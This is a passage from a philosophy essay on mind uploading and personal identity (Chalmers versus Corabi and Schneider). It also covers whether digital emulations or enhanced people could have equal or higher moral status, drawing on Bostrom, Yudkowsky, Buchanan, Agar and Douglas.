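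Chalmers answers that some things do jump from one place to another. When Yale moved to New Haven, its location could have changed the moment someone issued a decree, and a database can move between computers in much the same way. These examples show that there is no general rule against jumps. The comparison with people is weaker, because a university's location is a matter of official and legal agreement, and few people think their own survival depends on an agreement. Corabi and Schneider could say that people are more fundamental than universities, but Chalmers points out that their argument is meant to work even for materialists, who do not regard people as fundamental.

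They object that gradual uploading involves the same jump when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes to life. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the procedure, which has no such moment because a working brain exists throughout, first 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on. Any change in the person's location would happen one neuron at a time.

Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, engineers could upload the same stream to two places, and one person can't be two people. Chalmers replies that each new part has to work together with the rest of the brain. A second set that did not affect the brain would be only a backup, and if both sets affected it, they would form a single system with the brain. Engineers might later split this system in two, but such fission already raises the same problem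 for ordinary brains. His reply succeeds against the claim that uploading is especially suspect, but it does not explain what happens to a person who splits.

Chalmers is also unsure whether a person's survival involves a further fact, beyond all the facts about her brain, memories and stream of consciousness. He is more sympathetic to the view that it does not. In that case there are only various connections between earlier and later people, and he suspects that none of them gives anyone a special reason to care about her future self. Uploading would then be no worse than ordinary survival for people who came to care about their uploads as they now care about themselves.

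An intelligence explosion requires a series of successors, but it can happen whether or not people survive uploading. If Dave dies and DigiDave designs a better system, the sequence continues. Beliefs about survival could still affect what happens, since people who think that uploading is death will mostly refuse it. If everyone refused, this would be a defeater for an explosion that began with uploads, though not for one that began with other kinds of AI.

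The question of personal identity also arises for people who enhance themselves repeatedly. Chalmers thinks someone could survive even a complete change of cognitive architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. She might end up with little in common with her original self, just as a woman of eighty has little in common with the child she once was.

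### Does the material affect moral status?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle of substrate non-discrimination in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They compare this difference to skin colour, which makes no moral difference in itself. They defend a similar principle about origins, under which a being's moral status would not depend on whether parents had conceived it or engineers had built it.

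The principle is compatible with the biological views above. Seth could accept it and still deny moral status to a digital upload, because he doubts that the upload would have the same conscious experience as a person, or any conscious experience at all. The principle excludes only the claim that a being that suffers exactly as people do matters less because it is made of silicon. It does not cover a superintelligence whose functions and experiences differ from those of every human. To decide whether such a system had moral status, people would need to know which of its features matter.

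Many philosophers think that a being's interests count morally only if it is conscious, or at least able to feel pleasure and pain. Others think that having goals could be enough. If consciousness is necessary, people may have to decide how to treat a system before they know whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel expects companies to build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone can settle the question. Wrongly assuming that these systems feel nothing could lead people to mistreat beings who matter as much as humans do, while the opposite mistake could lead them to sacrifice human lives and interests for machines that have no interests.

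Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that when the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured by how long the experience lasts for the being that has it. An emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would live through almost 17 hours in one minute of clock time, so by their measure a minute of pain would be far worse for it than for a person with a biological brain.

Two beings can have equal moral status without having the same rights to everything, just as two strangers can matter equally when only one of them owns a house. Chalmers finds it natural to say that DigiDave has some rights but no claim to Dave's possessions while Dave is alive and still using them. Copying would make such questions much harder, because an emulation that made ten thousand copies of itself overnight would create ten thousand beings who might each claim a vote.

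### Could enhanced people have a higher moral status?

If beings with the same capacities have the same moral status, beings with greater capacities might have a higher one. Most people think that a person matters more than a mouse, and many explain this by abilities that mice lack, such as planning their lives or recognising duties. Enhanced people might exceed ordinary people in these same abilities.

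The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhancement would not give people a higher moral status. He treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone with enough of the relevant capacity, such as the ability to give reasons and hold others to account, is a person, and all persons have equal status. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to points inside a circle, some of which are nearer the centre than others, though all are equally inside. On Buchanan's view, enhanced people might reason far better than everyone else and still have the same moral status.

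Nicholas Agar, one of Buchanan's opponents, argued by induction in a 2013 article that there may be a level of moral status above that of persons, held by beings he calls post-persons. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Each level depends on mental capacities that the one below lacks. Ordinary people might be unable to describe the capacity that would give post-persons their higher status, just as a mouse cannot understand what a promise is.

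This shows that a higher level is conceivable, but it is weak evidence that one exists. The series has only two steps, and people can explain why each matters. A mouse, unlike a stone, can suffer, and a person, unlike a mouse, can object to how others treat her. Buchanan can fairly ask for a comparable explanation of the next step. Agar can reply that people should not expect an explanation, but the same reply would support any number of further levels.

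If differences in psychological capacity explain why people matter more than animals, Jeff McMahan asked, why should even larger differences stop mattering above a certain threshold? An alternative is the scalar view, on which status rises continuously with capacity. This avoids an arbitrary line, but if status increased with intelligence, a brilliant scientist would already matter more than someone with a learning disability, which almost everyone rejects.

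| View | People today | Enhanced people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Equal, if all are above it | Equal to everyone else | Explaining why only differences below the line matter |
| Several thresholds | Equal, if all are between the same two | Higher, if they cross another threshold | Saying what the further capacity is |
| Scalar | Unequal | Higher | Denying the equality of people today |

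The difference between the views grows as an intelligence explosion continues. On the simplest scalar view, status is proportional to intelligence, so after 49 rounds of 10% improvement, saving one enhanced person would be as important as saving a hundred ordinary people. On Buchanan's view, enhanced and ordinary people would count equally, however many rounds there were.

Enhanced people could have more at stake without having a higher moral status, so some cases that seem to require higher status may only involve larger interests. If an enhanced woman would live for another thousand years, she might lose more by dying than a man with forty years left. A doctor could save her for that reason while still giving equal weight to equal interests. Doctors today might likewise save a child before a very old patient without thinking the child has a higher status.

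In *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status*, Thomas Douglas (2013) thinks Buchanan has not ruled out a higher moral status or shown that it would be harmless to everyone else. People generally think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but many would accept it to save a million. If enhanced people had a higher status, saving fewer of them might justify killing an ordinary person. Agar considers this a reason not to create post-persons, beings with this higher status, since they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for great benefits, as researchers now sacrifice animals. Douglas points out that the enhanced people would gain protection against harm, so the overall distribution of protection need not get worse.

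His reply would be little comfort to the people who lost some of theirs. Anyone who defends experiments on mice by saying that mice are much less intelligent than people would need to explain why a superintelligence, which would be at least as far above people, could not use the same defence for experiments on people.
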